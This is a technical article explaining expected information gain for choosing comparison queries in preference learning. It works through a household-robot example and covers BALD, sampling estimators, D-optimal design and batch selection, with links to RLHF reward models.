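# Expected information gain as a way to choose questions in preference learning, and where it fails with human feedback

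## Learning what people want from comparisons

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from the choices that person makes. The choice is usually between two options, such as two routes a robot might take across a room or two replies a chatbot might give to the same message. A *query* is a question about which of the two the person prefers. Answering queries takes time and attention, so it matters which ones the system asks. A common rule is to ask the query whose answer should, on average, most reduce the system's uncertainty about the person's preferences. That average reduction is the query's *expected information gain*.

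The theory assumes that a person's choices reflect a *reward function*, a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. Writing this rule by hand is hard because people have trouble spelling out everything they want from a machine, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Asking for scores is not much better. People cannot reliably put a number on a single robot trajectory (the path a robot takes, with its positions and speeds over time), according to Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. For example, someone may struggle to decide whether a slow, smooth delivery of a cup of tea deserves a six or an eight.

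People could also show the robot what to do. Demonstrations work badly with a many-jointed arm, which few people can steer, and they can mislead even when steering is easy. Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

The main reason to use comparisons for text is that judging which of two answers is better is far easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as one of the core intuitions of the field. Some early language-model projects collected finer judgements, on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but reduced them to A or B before training.

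Comparisons are easy to give, but each carries little information, whereas a demonstration records what the person did at every moment of the task. The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one *bit*, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a system started with 1,000 equally likely candidate reward functions, it would need about ten answers to single one out, even if every answer were correct and halved the remaining candidates. In practice it usually needs more, because people make mistakes and questions seldom split the candidates evenly.

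The money adds up too. Lambert puts a *smaller* contract for language-model comparisons at about $500,000.

### A household robot with two things to learn

Take a robot that carries things around a house. Its owner cares how fast it moves and how far it stays from people. Engineers summarise each trajectory ξ by a short list of measurements, its *features* φ(ξ): here the average speed in metres per second and the closest distance to any person in metres. The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

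R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = (speed weight × speed) + (distance weight × distance)

The robot can measure φ for any trajectory it might take but does not know w, so learning what the owner wants now means learning two numbers. The linear form restricts which preferences the robot can represent. With a positive weight on distance, farther is always better, and no choice of w can express "about a metre is right". Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible way of fitting curves, for this sort of reason.

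To learn w from choices, the robot also needs a *response model*: the assumed probability of each answer, given the reward function and the query. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

P(owner chooses A over B) = σ(β × [R(A) − R(B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When the two rewards are equal, the probability that the owner picks A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The noise scale β sets how closely the owner's choices follow the rewards. At β = 0 the owner chooses at random, and at a very large β the owner almost never picks the worse option.

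Only the difference in reward between options matters, so adding ten points to every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. β and w enter the formula only as a product, so choices alone don't show whether an owner has mild preferences and answers carefully or has strong preferences and answers carelessly. The formula is also an assumption about how people choose, and it can be wrong.

Now suppose that only two settings of w are possible. Under the "brisk" setting the weights on speed and distance are 8 and 2, and under the "roomy" setting they are 2 and 8. The robot shows its owner trajectory A, which moves at 1.0 m/s and passes half a metre from a person, and trajectory B, which moves at 0.5 m/s and passes a metre away. Before the answer comes, the robot gives each setting a probability of one half. That starting distribution is the *prior*. The owner chooses A. By Bayes' rule,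 the robot multiplies each setting's prior probability by the chance of the observed answer under that setting, then rescales so that the results add up to one. The outcome is the *posterior*, the system's probability distribution over reward functions after the answers so far. With β = 1 the numbers are these:

| Setting | R(A) | R(B) | Chance of choosing A | Prior | Posterior after "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
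| Brisk (8, 2) | 9 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Roomy (2, 8) | 6 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

One answer has nearly settled the matter, but only because β = 1 makes this owner's choices quite reliable when the options differ by three points. With β = 1/3, the chance of choosing A would be 73% under brisk and 27% under roomy, and the same answer would raise the probability of brisk only to 73%. If the owner saw the same pair again and chose B, the posterior would return to one half each.

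The robot handles each further answer the same way, by multiplying in another factor. This assumes that each answer depends only on the query and w, not on earlier answers. In practice, the weights are continuous, so no table can list every possible value. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh instead represent the posterior by a set of randomly drawn values of w, with more draws where the posterior is higher. The prior need not be flat. In one method in Bıyık's thesis, the owner first gives a few rough demonstrations, which set the prior, and comparisons then refine it.

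### Two reasons for not knowing the answer

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. In the example, the robot began with one bit of uncertainty about w. The dependable owner's answer reduced this to 0.28 bits, and the same answer from the less dependable owner would have reduced it to 0.84.

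Entropy also applies to answers, where the same value can arise for different reasons. Before the first answer, brisk and roomy were equally likely and favoured opposite trajectories, so the robot's prediction for A against B was 50–50, which is one bit of entropy. In a different query, both trajectories move at 0.7 m/s and pass 0.8 metres from the nearest person, one to the left of the sofa and one to the right. Their features match, so their rewards are equal under either setting, and the prediction is again 50–50.

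The robot is equally unsure of the answer in both cases. In the first, it is unsure mainly because it does not know w. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more answers would remove. In the sofa query, all of the uncertainty is *answer noise* (also called *aleatoric* uncertainty), which would remain even if the robot knew w perfectly. Asking about the sofa a hundred times would not change the robot's posterior. The owner may well have a firm opinion about the sofa, but these two features cannot express it.

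Most queries mix uncertainty about the person's preferences with noise in their answers. Even A against B contains some noise, because an owner whose type is known would still give the unexpected answer about one time in twenty. A system that always asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict cannot tell the two queries apart. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives a better target, a question that the model is uncertain about but the person can answer clearly.

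### The active learning loop

In *active learning*, the learner chooses its own data. The system keeps a posterior and scores every candidate query using a *selection criterion*, which many papers call an acquisition function. It asks the person the highest-scoring query, updates the posterior with the answer, and repeats until the money runs out or the person no longer wants to answer. Planning the best whole sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable, so nearly everyone picks one query, or one batch, at a time.

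Choosing which questions to ask may make it possible to learn the same amount from fewer answers. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates this with a simpler task than preference learning, sorting 400 artificial data points into two classes. A classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 randomly chosen points, and 90% when trained on 30 points chosen near the boundary, where it was least certain. The gap was smaller on real text, where the task was to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, accuracy was 73% with random selection and 81% with selection by uncertainty.

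The system can choose queries from a fixed *pool*, say a few thousand recorded trajectories, so that it only has to score existing options. Or it can *synthesise* new options by searching over all possible trajectories for the pair with the best score. Theory supports synthesis. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) finds that learning from noisy comparisons is difficult when the learner doesn't choose them, but gives strong guarantees when it can construct its own.

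Questions chosen to be informative can be hard for people to answer. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Eric Baum and Kevin Lang let a neural network generate images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids of several characters that nobody could recognise. This problem doesn't arise when no human has to answer. For example, a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own yeast experiments cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments.

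Robotics researchers have used both sources of queries. In a driving simulator described in the Stanford course, the car drove erratically before any queries, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70. However, synthesising each pair is slow, and participants in one user study complained about the wait. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh therefore choose queries in batches, which several people can answer in parallel. The queries in a batch must differ from one another as well as score highly, because ten near-copies of the best query would provide mostly the same information.

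Developers of language models use the same elements in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. An annotator sees a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred another model's reply, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that the information might be out of date.

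Developers then fit a *reward model*, a learned estimate of the reward function, to many such choices. They usually start from an existing language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. The new layer again computes w·φ, but in a mid-sized model φ has 4,096 entries instead of two, and no engineer picked them. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book stresses that this one number has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else. Further training adjusts the language model towards replies that score highly.

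Developers can apply active selection when they choose which prompts and replies to show annotators. This falls between selecting queries from a pool and synthesizing them, because the replies are newly generated but still readable. Lambert stresses that the replies should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so the pool has to change as the model does. Annotators' answers arrive in weekly batches rather than one at a time, and maintaining a posterior over a network of this size is also difficult.

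### Which query next?

The loop runs with any score at all, including a random number. By what score, then, should a system choose its next query?

One way to choose questions is to ask whichever should teach the most about the reward function. This is the rule of expected information gain, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) applied to robots in *Asking Easy Questions*. Another is to ask only questions whose answers could change the system's behaviour. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) therefore bases its score on regret, the reward lost by acting on a wrong estimate. A third approach fits questions to what people can perceive and attend to, so that nobody has to judge Baum and Lang's unreadable characters. The last and least ambitious approach is to show random pairs or pairs of clearly unequal quality. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found random pairs about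 as useful as actively selected ones for training small language models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used pairs of clearly unequal quality and matched standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels.

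## Computing expected information gain for a noisy two-way answer

Expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy of the current distribution over reward functions, H(w), minus the entropy that will remain once the person has answered, averaged over the two possible answers:

EIG = H(w) − [P(A) × H(w | A) + P(B) × H(w | B)]

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities the system assigns to the two answers, and H(w | A) is the entropy that remains if the answer is A. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace the rule to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it for choosing scientific experiments.

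A single answer can leave the system less sure than it was. If the household robot's owner contradicts an earlier answer about the same pair, the robot's probability for the brisk setting falls from 90% to 50%, and its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Averaged over both possible answers, however, entropy cannot rise, so EIG is never negative. It is zero only when the answer has the same probability under every reward function still considered possible. EIG also doesn't depend on units, so if the engineers measure speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the weights change but the EIG of every query stays the same.

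### Two forms of the same number

The definition asks for entropies of w, which are awkward to compute. A short derivation removes them. Write the expected fall in entropy as an average over every combination of reward function and answer:

EIG = average of log₂ [P(w | answer) / P(w)]

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of posterior to prior equals the ratio of P(answer | w) to P(answer). Substitute that and split the logarithm, and the result contains only entropies of the answer:

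EIG = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

For a two-way answer each of these is the entropy of a coin flip. Let p_w be the chance of A under reward function w, let p̄ be the average of p_w over the posterior, and let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). Then

EIG = h(p̄) − average of h(p_w)

The term h(p̄) is the system's total uncertainty about what the person will say, and the average of h(p_w) is the part due to answer noise. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty. Both forms equal the *mutual information* between the answer and the reward function, which is symmetric, so learning the answer tells the system as much about w, on average, as learning w would tell it about the answer.

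Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, named the answer form BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. A query scores high when the reward functions each predict the answer confidently but disagree about what it will be.

They preferred the answer form mostly for computational reasons. It needs only the posterior that the system already has, whereas the definition requires a hypothetical posterior for every candidate query and every possible answer. With 500,000 candidate pairs, the system would have to compute a million posteriors before the robot asks its first question. It would then have to estimate the entropy of each one, and entropies of distributions over many parameters are notoriously hard to estimate from samples. For a Gaussian process, which has infinitely many parameters, the definition isn't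 well posed.

Choosing questions by h(p̄) alone, which statisticians call *maximum entropy sampling*, is harmless when every measurement has the same amount of noise, as with a thermometer that is equally inaccurate at all temperatures. The noise in comparisons varies from pair to pair, because people answer some almost deterministically and others almost at random. Dropping the noise term would therefore put the two routes around the sofa back at the top of the list.

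### Three queries worked through

The household robot again gives the brisk weights (8, 2) and the roomy weights (2, 8) a probability of one half each, with β = 1. It can ask about three pairs:

| Pair | Chance of A if brisk | Chance of A if roomy | h(p̄) | Average h(p_w) | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is 0.37 m/s faster and passes 0.37 m closer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
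| Left or right of the sofa | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| A is 0.6 m/s faster and passes 0.1 m closer | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.732 | 0.526 | 0.206 |

The definition gives the same number for the pair in the top row. Either answer makes the posterior probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits. An answer about the sofa pair doesn't change the probabilities, so its gain is zero by both calculations.

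For the pair with the 0.6 m/s difference, both settings favour A, so the robot expects to hear "A" about 80% of the time. That answer teaches it little and leaves 0.96 bits of uncertainty. The answer "B" would leave only 0.17 bits, because a brisk owner would almost never give it. But "B" comes only one time in five, so the question is mediocre even though one of its answers is very revealing. Weighted by their probabilities, the two answers leave 0.794 bits, so the expected gain is again 0.206 bits (1 − 0.794).

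### Estimating the score from samples

Real weights are continuous, so the average over w becomes an integral with no exact solution. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues replace it with an average over M samples from the posterior. Their estimator is a double sum, over the samples and over the possible answers:

EIG ≈ (1/M) Σ_answers Σ_m P(answer | w_m) × log₂ [M × P(answer | w_m) / Σ_k P(answer | w_k)]

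This looks different from BALD but is the same calculation with the terms rearranged. For two-way answers, a program can run it like this:

1. Draw M weight vectors w₁, …, w_M from the current posterior.
2. For each candidate pair, compute the feature difference ψ = φ(A) − φ(B).
3. For each draw, compute the chance of answer A, p_m = σ(β × w_m·ψ).
4. Average these chances to get p̄.
5. Score the pair as h(p̄) minus the average of h(p_m).
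6. Ask the pair with the highest score, then draw new samples from the updated posterior.

For example, if four draws give chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, then p̄ = 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.993 bits. The average entropy of the four separate predictions is 0.699 bits, so the score is the difference, 0.294 bits.

Scoring K candidates with M draws and d features takes about K × M × d multiplications, plus one evaluation of the logistic function for each combination of candidate and draw. Bıyık and colleagues scored 500,000 randomly generated pairs. With 100 draws, that takes 50 million evaluations of the logistic function, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The program uses the same draws for every candidate, so it generates them only once per question.

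Producing the draws can be the slower part. The usual method is a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time where the posterior is higher, and each step requires evaluating the response model on every answer so far. To speed up the walk, Biyik and colleagues substitute a simpler response model at this stage, min(1, exp(±w·ψ)), with the sign depending on the answer. They use 1,000 draws, which carry less information than 1,000 independent ones would because successive positions of a random walk resemble each other.

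### How the estimate goes wrong

With few draws, the estimate is too low on average. The sample average p̄ varies around its true value, and h bends downwards, so the average of h(p̄) is lower than h at the true value (*Jensen's inequality*). The noise term is a plain average, so it does not have this bias.

With a single draw, p̄ = p₁, so the two terms cancel and every query in the pool scores zero. With two draws, the 0.9/0.1 pair scores zero when both draws come from the same setting, which happens half the time, and 0.531 otherwise. The average is 0.266, half the true value. When the posterior is fairly narrow, the estimate from M draws averages approximately (1 − 1/M) times the true value. At M = 100 it is about one per cent too low on average, and because this proportion is much the same for every pair, it barely changes the ranking.

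Random error is a larger problem. When the posterior is narrow, the score is in effect an estimate of a variance. The standard error of a variance estimated from M independent draws from a normal distribution is √(2/(M − 1)) times the variance. This is 4% for 1,000 draws, 14% for 100 and 71% for five.

The system then picks the pair with the highest score, and because the scores are noisy, that score tends to be too high. If 500,000 pairs were equally informative and the errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would be nearly five standard errors above the true value. At M = 100, that pair would look at least two thirds better than it is. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the same draws are used to score every pair. With four features, the spread of the draws comes down to ten variances and covariances, so there are far fewer than 500,000 independent errors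 and the highest score is less inflated. With thousands of features and a handful of draws, this protection is gone.

Picking an overrated pair does no harm if the pairs are equally good. It does harm if it displaces a better pair, or if the system relies on the score itself. Bıyık and colleagues stop asking questions once no query's EIG exceeds the penalty set for asking it, so an inflated top score would prolong the questioning after it had stopped being worthwhile. Scoring the top few candidates again with fresh draws is a precaution that takes little computation.

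Researchers in experimental design often warn of the opposite problem, that sampled EIG is too *high*, because they are describing a different estimator. When the outcome is a continuous measurement, a program cannot sum over all outcomes, so it simulates N of them and estimates the probability of each with M further draws of the parameters. This is called *nested Monte Carlo*. The estimator takes the negative logarithm of each estimated probability. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the EIG estimate is biased upwards. Huan and colleagues show a four-dimensional example in which this bias varies so much between designs that it hides the location of the true maximum.

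Nesting also converges slowly. For a budget of T evaluations, *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026) gives the best split as roughly T^(2/3) simulated outcomes with T^(1/3) inner draws each, and the mean squared error then shrinks only as 1/T^(2/3). Two-way comparisons are about the easiest case computationally, because summing over a finite set of possible answers makes the inner draws unnecessary. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that the mean squared error then shrinks at the ordinary rate of 1/N for N draws. Up to constants, a million evaluations reduce the squared error by a factor of 10,000 with nesting and by a factor of a million without it.

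### Where the draws come from when the reward function is not linear

A *Gaussian process* represents the reward function as a random curve, and for any two options it supplies the mean μ and variance v of the reward difference. A program could draw reward differences from that bell curve and run the algorithm above. Houlsby and colleagues found a formula that makes the draws unnecessary:

EIG ≈ h(Φ(μ / √(v + 1))) − C × exp(−μ² / (2(v + C²))) / √(v + C²), with C = √(π ln 2 / 2) ≈ 1.04

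Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, used here in place of the logistic function σ, and the reward difference is scaled so that the answer noise has variance one. The formula treats the posterior as Gaussian and approximates the entropy curve h(Φ(x)) by a Gaussian-shaped curve, which introduces an error of at most 0.27% in the noise term. For a pair that the model predicts to be a tie (μ = 0), the score is zero if the model is certain of the tie (v = 0), 0.28 bits at v = 1, and 0.67 bits at v = 9.

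The variance of the difference is not the sum of the two separate variances. Bıyık and colleagues, who adapted the formula to robot trajectories, compute it as

v = Var(R(A)) + Var(R(B)) − 2 Cov(R(A), R(B))

Two trajectories can both have very uncertain rewards and still make a poor query if their rewards would rise and fall together. In the extreme case, the trajectories are identical, so the difference between their rewards has zero variance and the query has the lowest possible EIG. *Volume removal*, an older score, rates such a pair as highly as any other.

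A closed formula can take more computation than sampling. *Feedback Coding for Active Learning* (2021) includes both the sampling estimator and a version of Houlsby and colleagues' formula for logistic regression. The number of operations the formula needs per candidate grows with the square of the number of features, reaching about 17 million for a reward model with 4,096 features. Scoring a candidate for the same model with 100 existing draws takes about 400,000 operations.

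For neural networks, engineers usually approximate the posterior with an *ensemble*. They train several networks on the same answers from different random starting points and treat each network as one draw, so that p_m is the m-th network's prediction. Active learning has long ranked queries by disagreement within a committee of models, and BALD puts that disagreement on a precise scale. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) instead takes its draws from a single network by *dropout*, switching off a random part of the network at prediction time and counting each pattern as one draw. To score several questions together, it has to keep each pattern fixed across all of them, so that the predictions in a draw come from one consistent model. One of its experiments used ten draws. By the rule above, a variance estimated from ten bell-curve draws has a standard error of 47%. The draws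 also may not resemble the real posterior.

### When the posterior is nearly settled

After many answers, the remaining reward functions make similar predictions for every pair, and EIG simplifies. Here Δ is the reward difference R(A) − R(B), and β = 1. Logarithms are natural, so information is measured in *nats* (one nat is 1.44 bits).

Near the average prediction p, the entropy curve is close to a parabola with curvature −1/[p(1 − p)]. The gap between the entropy of the average and the average of the entropies is therefore

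EIG ≈ Var(p_w) / [2p(1 − p)]

The logistic function has slope p(1 − p), so a small change in Δ changes the prediction by p(1 − p) times as much, and Var(p_w) ≈ [p(1 − p)]² × Var(Δ). Putting the two together,

EIG ≈ ½ p(1 − p) Var(Δ)

With p = 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, this is ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. With the same variance and p = 0.9, it is 0.0018 nats.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so as learning proceeds, the highest-scoring pairs are increasingly those the model predicts to be near-ties. Early questions also have predictions near 50–50, but because the reward functions make strongly conflicting predictions. The robot gives each answer to the 0.9/0.1 pair about an even chance, while the owner, who has only one reward function, finds the choice easy. Late in learning, the remaining reward functions all predict that the owner hardly cares which option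 is chosen. In the simulations of Bıyık and colleagues in *Asking Easy Questions*, information gain reduced wrong answers especially in the early queries, as this reasoning predicts.

Two options can be predicted to tie even if they differ a lot. The variance of Δ grows with the square of the feature difference, so among ties, the EIG is highest for pairs with large differences. Suppose the robot is nearly sure that the weights are 8 for speed and 2 for distance, with an independent standard deviation of 0.2 on each. If trajectory A is 0.25 m/s faster than trajectory B and passes one metre closer, the rewards balance exactly and the variance of Δ is about 0.04. If both differences were a tenth as large, the pair would still tie, but the variance, and with it the EIG, would fall to a hundredth. Late questions therefore tend to set a large gain on one feature against a large loss on another.

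This depends on having more than one feature to trade off. If the robot measured speed alone, the only tied pairs would have equal speeds, and asking about them would give no information. The product p(1 − p) × Var(Δ) would then be greatest at an intermediate gap in speed, where the robot already assigns a probability of about 92% to one answer.

Canal, Massimino and colleagues, in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, turned similar reasoning into a selection rule. They model a person's taste as a point in a space of items, and the person tends to choose the nearer of two items. They proved that, for queries balanced at the system's best estimate, EIG has a nearly tight lower bound that rises with the variance in the direction the query tests. Their rule therefore picks balanced pairs with the greatest variance, without computing entropy. In simulated 40-question searches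 of a food data set, the rule did about as well as sampled EIG.

### Fisher information and D-optimal design

The near-tie formula also follows from a much older branch of statistics. *Fisher information* measures how tightly one observation pins down the parameters near a given value. For a Bradley–Terry comparison it is p(1 − p) ψψᵀ, a matrix that contains every product of two entries of the feature difference ψ. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights under the posterior, *D-optimal design* chooses the query that most reduces the volume of the ellipsoid in which the weights probably lie. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the gain from one pair as

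log(1 + p(1 − p) × ψᵀΣψ)

The quantity ψᵀΣψ is Var(Δ). For small x, log(1 + x) is close to x, so half the D-optimal gain is close to the near-tie formula. Huan and colleagues show that when the data are linear in the parameters and the noise is Gaussian, maximising EIG is equivalent to choosing a Bayesian D-optimal design. Comparisons meet neither condition, so the two criteria agree only once the posterior is narrow. For a predicted tie with a variance of 0.04, half the D-optimal gain and the near-tie formula differ by half a per cent. With a variance of 4, the true EIG is about 0.23 nats, while half the D-optimal gain is 0.35 and the near-tie formula gives 0.50.

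Early on, then, these shortcuts overrate the pairs with the widest uncertainty. D-optimal design also computes p from a single best estimate of the weights, so it cannot account for different reward functions predicting different answers. Its advantage is simplicity, since it needs no posterior draws, only one matrix that the system updates after each answer. It also works for neural networks if the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's parameters replaces the hand-picked features.

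### One question at a time, or several at once

All these scores measure only the immediate benefit of a question, so selecting by them is *greedy*. A question that gains little by itself may split the reward functions into groups that a good follow-up could then separate, but a one-step score leaves out that later benefit. Huan and colleagues describe methods that plan several experiments ahead with dynamic programming or reinforcement learning. Houlsby and colleagues cite results that the one-step rule can nevertheless come close to the best possible plan.

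When a robot must choose a batch of questions before seeing any answers, adding up their individual scores can overstate the batch's expected information gain. Choosing the batch with the highest sum amounts to taking the questions at the top of the list. Suppose the household robot puts the 0.9/0.1 pair into a batch twice. The two scores add up to 1.06 bits, but the robot had only one bit of uncertainty to start with.

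The correct score treats the answers as one combined outcome:

EIG(batch) = H(all answers together) − sum of the average answer noise of each

Under the response model, the answers are independent once w is known, so their noise terms add. Before w is known, one answer helps to predict the next, so the joint entropy of the answers is less than the sum of their individual entropies. For the repeated pair, the two answers match 82% of the time, their joint entropy is 1.68 bits instead of 2, and the batch gives 0.74 bits of information, of which the second copy contributes 0.21. Adding the two questions' separate gains overstates the batch's value by 0.32 bits, which is the overlap between the answers. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) identifies this overlap in general as the total correlation.

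The joint score is hard to compute for two reasons. First, a batch of b comparisons has 2^b possible sets of answers, which is 1,024 for ten questions and about a billion for thirty. Kirsch and colleagues, whose images had ten or more possible labels, listed every combination of labels for roughly the first four items in a batch and sampled 10,000 combinations after that. The second and bigger obstacle is the number of possible batches. Biyik and colleagues calculate that finding the best ten queries out of 200 would require scoring about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ sets. Kirsch and colleagues instead build the batch one item at a time, always adding the one that raises the joint score most. This takes fewer than 2,000 evaluations for the same problem, and the resulting batch always has at least 63% of the best achievable score.

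One experiment compared summed scores with a joint score for choosing batches of ten pictures of handwritten digits. The pool held three slightly noisy copies of every picture. Selection by summed scores did worse than random selection because it kept choosing copies. The joint score did not have this problem. On the original pictures, a classifier needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy with the joint score and 120 with summed scores. These labels were for images, not preferences, but summing scores double counts in the same way for both.

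Methods that need less computation score each query individually and enforce variety separately. One of Biyik and colleagues' methods starts with the 200 highest-scoring queries, finds the two with the most similar feature differences, drops the one with the lower score and repeats until ten remain. Their best-performing method uses a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution that gives more weight to sets whose members score highly and lie far apart. Among formulas based on Fisher information, the log-determinant used in D-optimal design accounts for overlap between questions. A common simplification replaces it with the trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) points out that this makes the score additive again, so it no longer accounts for overlap.

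Even the joint score does not always prevent near-copies. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) contains a simple two-class problem in which maximizing the joint score selects similar points where the labels are noisy. The log-determinant formula shows how the same can happen with comparisons. Late in learning, ten copies of the tie with variance 0.04 have a joint gain of ½ ln(1.10) = 0.048 nats, hardly less than the 0.050 from adding their separate gains. When every answer is mostly noise, repetition is a sensible way to average the noise out, but only if the person's errors are independent from one copy to the next. Someone who sees the same pair ten times in an afternoon will probably remember the first choice and repeat it, in which case the other nine answers add almost nothing.

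## The case for asking whatever teaches most about the reward

People who choose questions by expected information gain (EIG) treat each question as an experiment to learn the reward function. They choose the question they expect to teach them most about it, and only later consider how to use that knowledge. Houlsby and colleagues describe the aim as narrowing down the possible hypotheses as fast as possible.

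In 1979, the statistician José Bernardo gave a reason to value the fall in entropy that Lindley's 1956 rule measures. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) restates it. Suppose the system must publish a forecast that gives a probability to every possible reward function, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. This scoring rule is *proper*, which means that the system gets the highest expected score by publishing its actual posterior. The EIG of a question equals the average rise in this score from hearing the answer before publishing.

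The household robot starts with brisk and roomy at one half each, so its score without any question is log₂ 0.5 = −1. Suppose it first asks about a pair that a brisk owner answers "A" 90% of the time and a roomy owner 10% of the time. It can then give probability 0.9 to the setting the answer favors. That setting is the true one nine times in ten, which gives a score of log₂ 0.9 = −0.15, and otherwise the score is log₂ 0.1 = −3.32. The average is −0.469, an improvement of 0.531, which is the pair's EIG in bits. If the robot exaggerated its confidence by publishing 0.99 instead of 0.9, its average score would fall to −0.68.

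EIG is therefore the right criterion for a forecaster whose only job is to report probabilities well. Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that Bernardo's argument also assumes that the answers come from the chosen response model.

David MacKay brought expected information gain to machine learning in 1992 to let a learner select its own data. Houlsby and colleagues list his paper among those that needed a Gaussian or low-dimensional approximation, which they avoid by computing the gain from the possible answers. They also showed that preference learning is a special case of binary classification in which each item is a pair of options and swapping the options flips the class. Any method for choosing which items to label could therefore also choose which options to compare.

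### What the score offers

A system can compute EIG without knowing what the reward function will be used for. Houlsby and colleagues accept that most learners are ultimately meant to perform well in use. But the designer may not know which situations will come up or how serious each mistake will be, or may want one reward function to serve several purposes. A household robot, for example, may have to learn its owner's tastes before anyone has decided which errands it will run. Because EIG doesn't depend on the intended use, the robot may ask about parameters that never affect its behaviour, an objection covered under the next view.

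In experiments by Houlsby and colleagues, choosing labels without knowing the later task did little harm. They compared BALD, their version of EIG, with eight other ways of choosing labels. The closest competitor was a decision-theoretic method that minimised expected errors on the test points. It needed a median of 1.4 more labels than BALD to reach 97.5% of the accuracy available from the whole pool, so the two performed about equally well. But the decision-theoretic method was given the locations of the test points in advance and took much longer to run.

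Three of their datasets were preference tasks made by turning numerical data into comparisons, so no people were asked to compare anything. BALD clearly beat random selection overall, but on one of the three it did poorly for the first few questions. They suspected that a model with fixed settings was overfitting to very little data, and suggested choosing the first few questions at random.

The discount for answer noise mattered most on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points along the boundary between the classes. Maximum entropy sampling, which has no such discount, did badly there, but it did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets because they contained little noise.

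EIG also applies to any kind of answer for which the designer can write down probabilities. The information gained when a person picks the best of five options, declares a tie or steers the robot by hand can all be measured in bits. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) use this to argue that a robot should collect demonstrations before asking questions. The robot doesn't choose what a demonstration contains, but it can choose better questions after seeing one. Their proof works for a single question. For several, it needs the questions chosen one at a time after the demonstration to be at least as informative together as those chosen without it, and choosing them one at a time doesn't guarantee that.

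### The quarrel with volume removal

When Bıyık and colleagues wrote *Asking Easy Questions* in 2019, a popular score in robotics was *volume removal*. Just before the robot rescales its probabilities in Bayes' rule, they add up to less than one, and the missing part is the volume that the answer has removed. If p̄ is the robot's predicted chance of "A", then "A" removes 1 − p̄ and "B" removes p̄. The expected volume removed is

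p̄ × (1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄) × p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

This score is largest, at one half, when p̄ = 0.5. If the person is shown the same trajectory twice, every reward function gives each copy a 50% chance of being chosen, so p̄ = 0.5 and no other question can score higher. The EIG of this question is h(0.5) − h(0.5) = 0, the lowest possible value. With K options, the score is one minus the sum of the squared average probabilities, and K identical options reach its maximum of 1 − 1/K.

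Nearly identical options cause similar trouble to identical ones. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that clears plates from a table and must learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for them. Any speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely to be the owner's favourite. With volume removal, the robot asks whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. A perfectly accurate answer would halve the range of possible favourites, but nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

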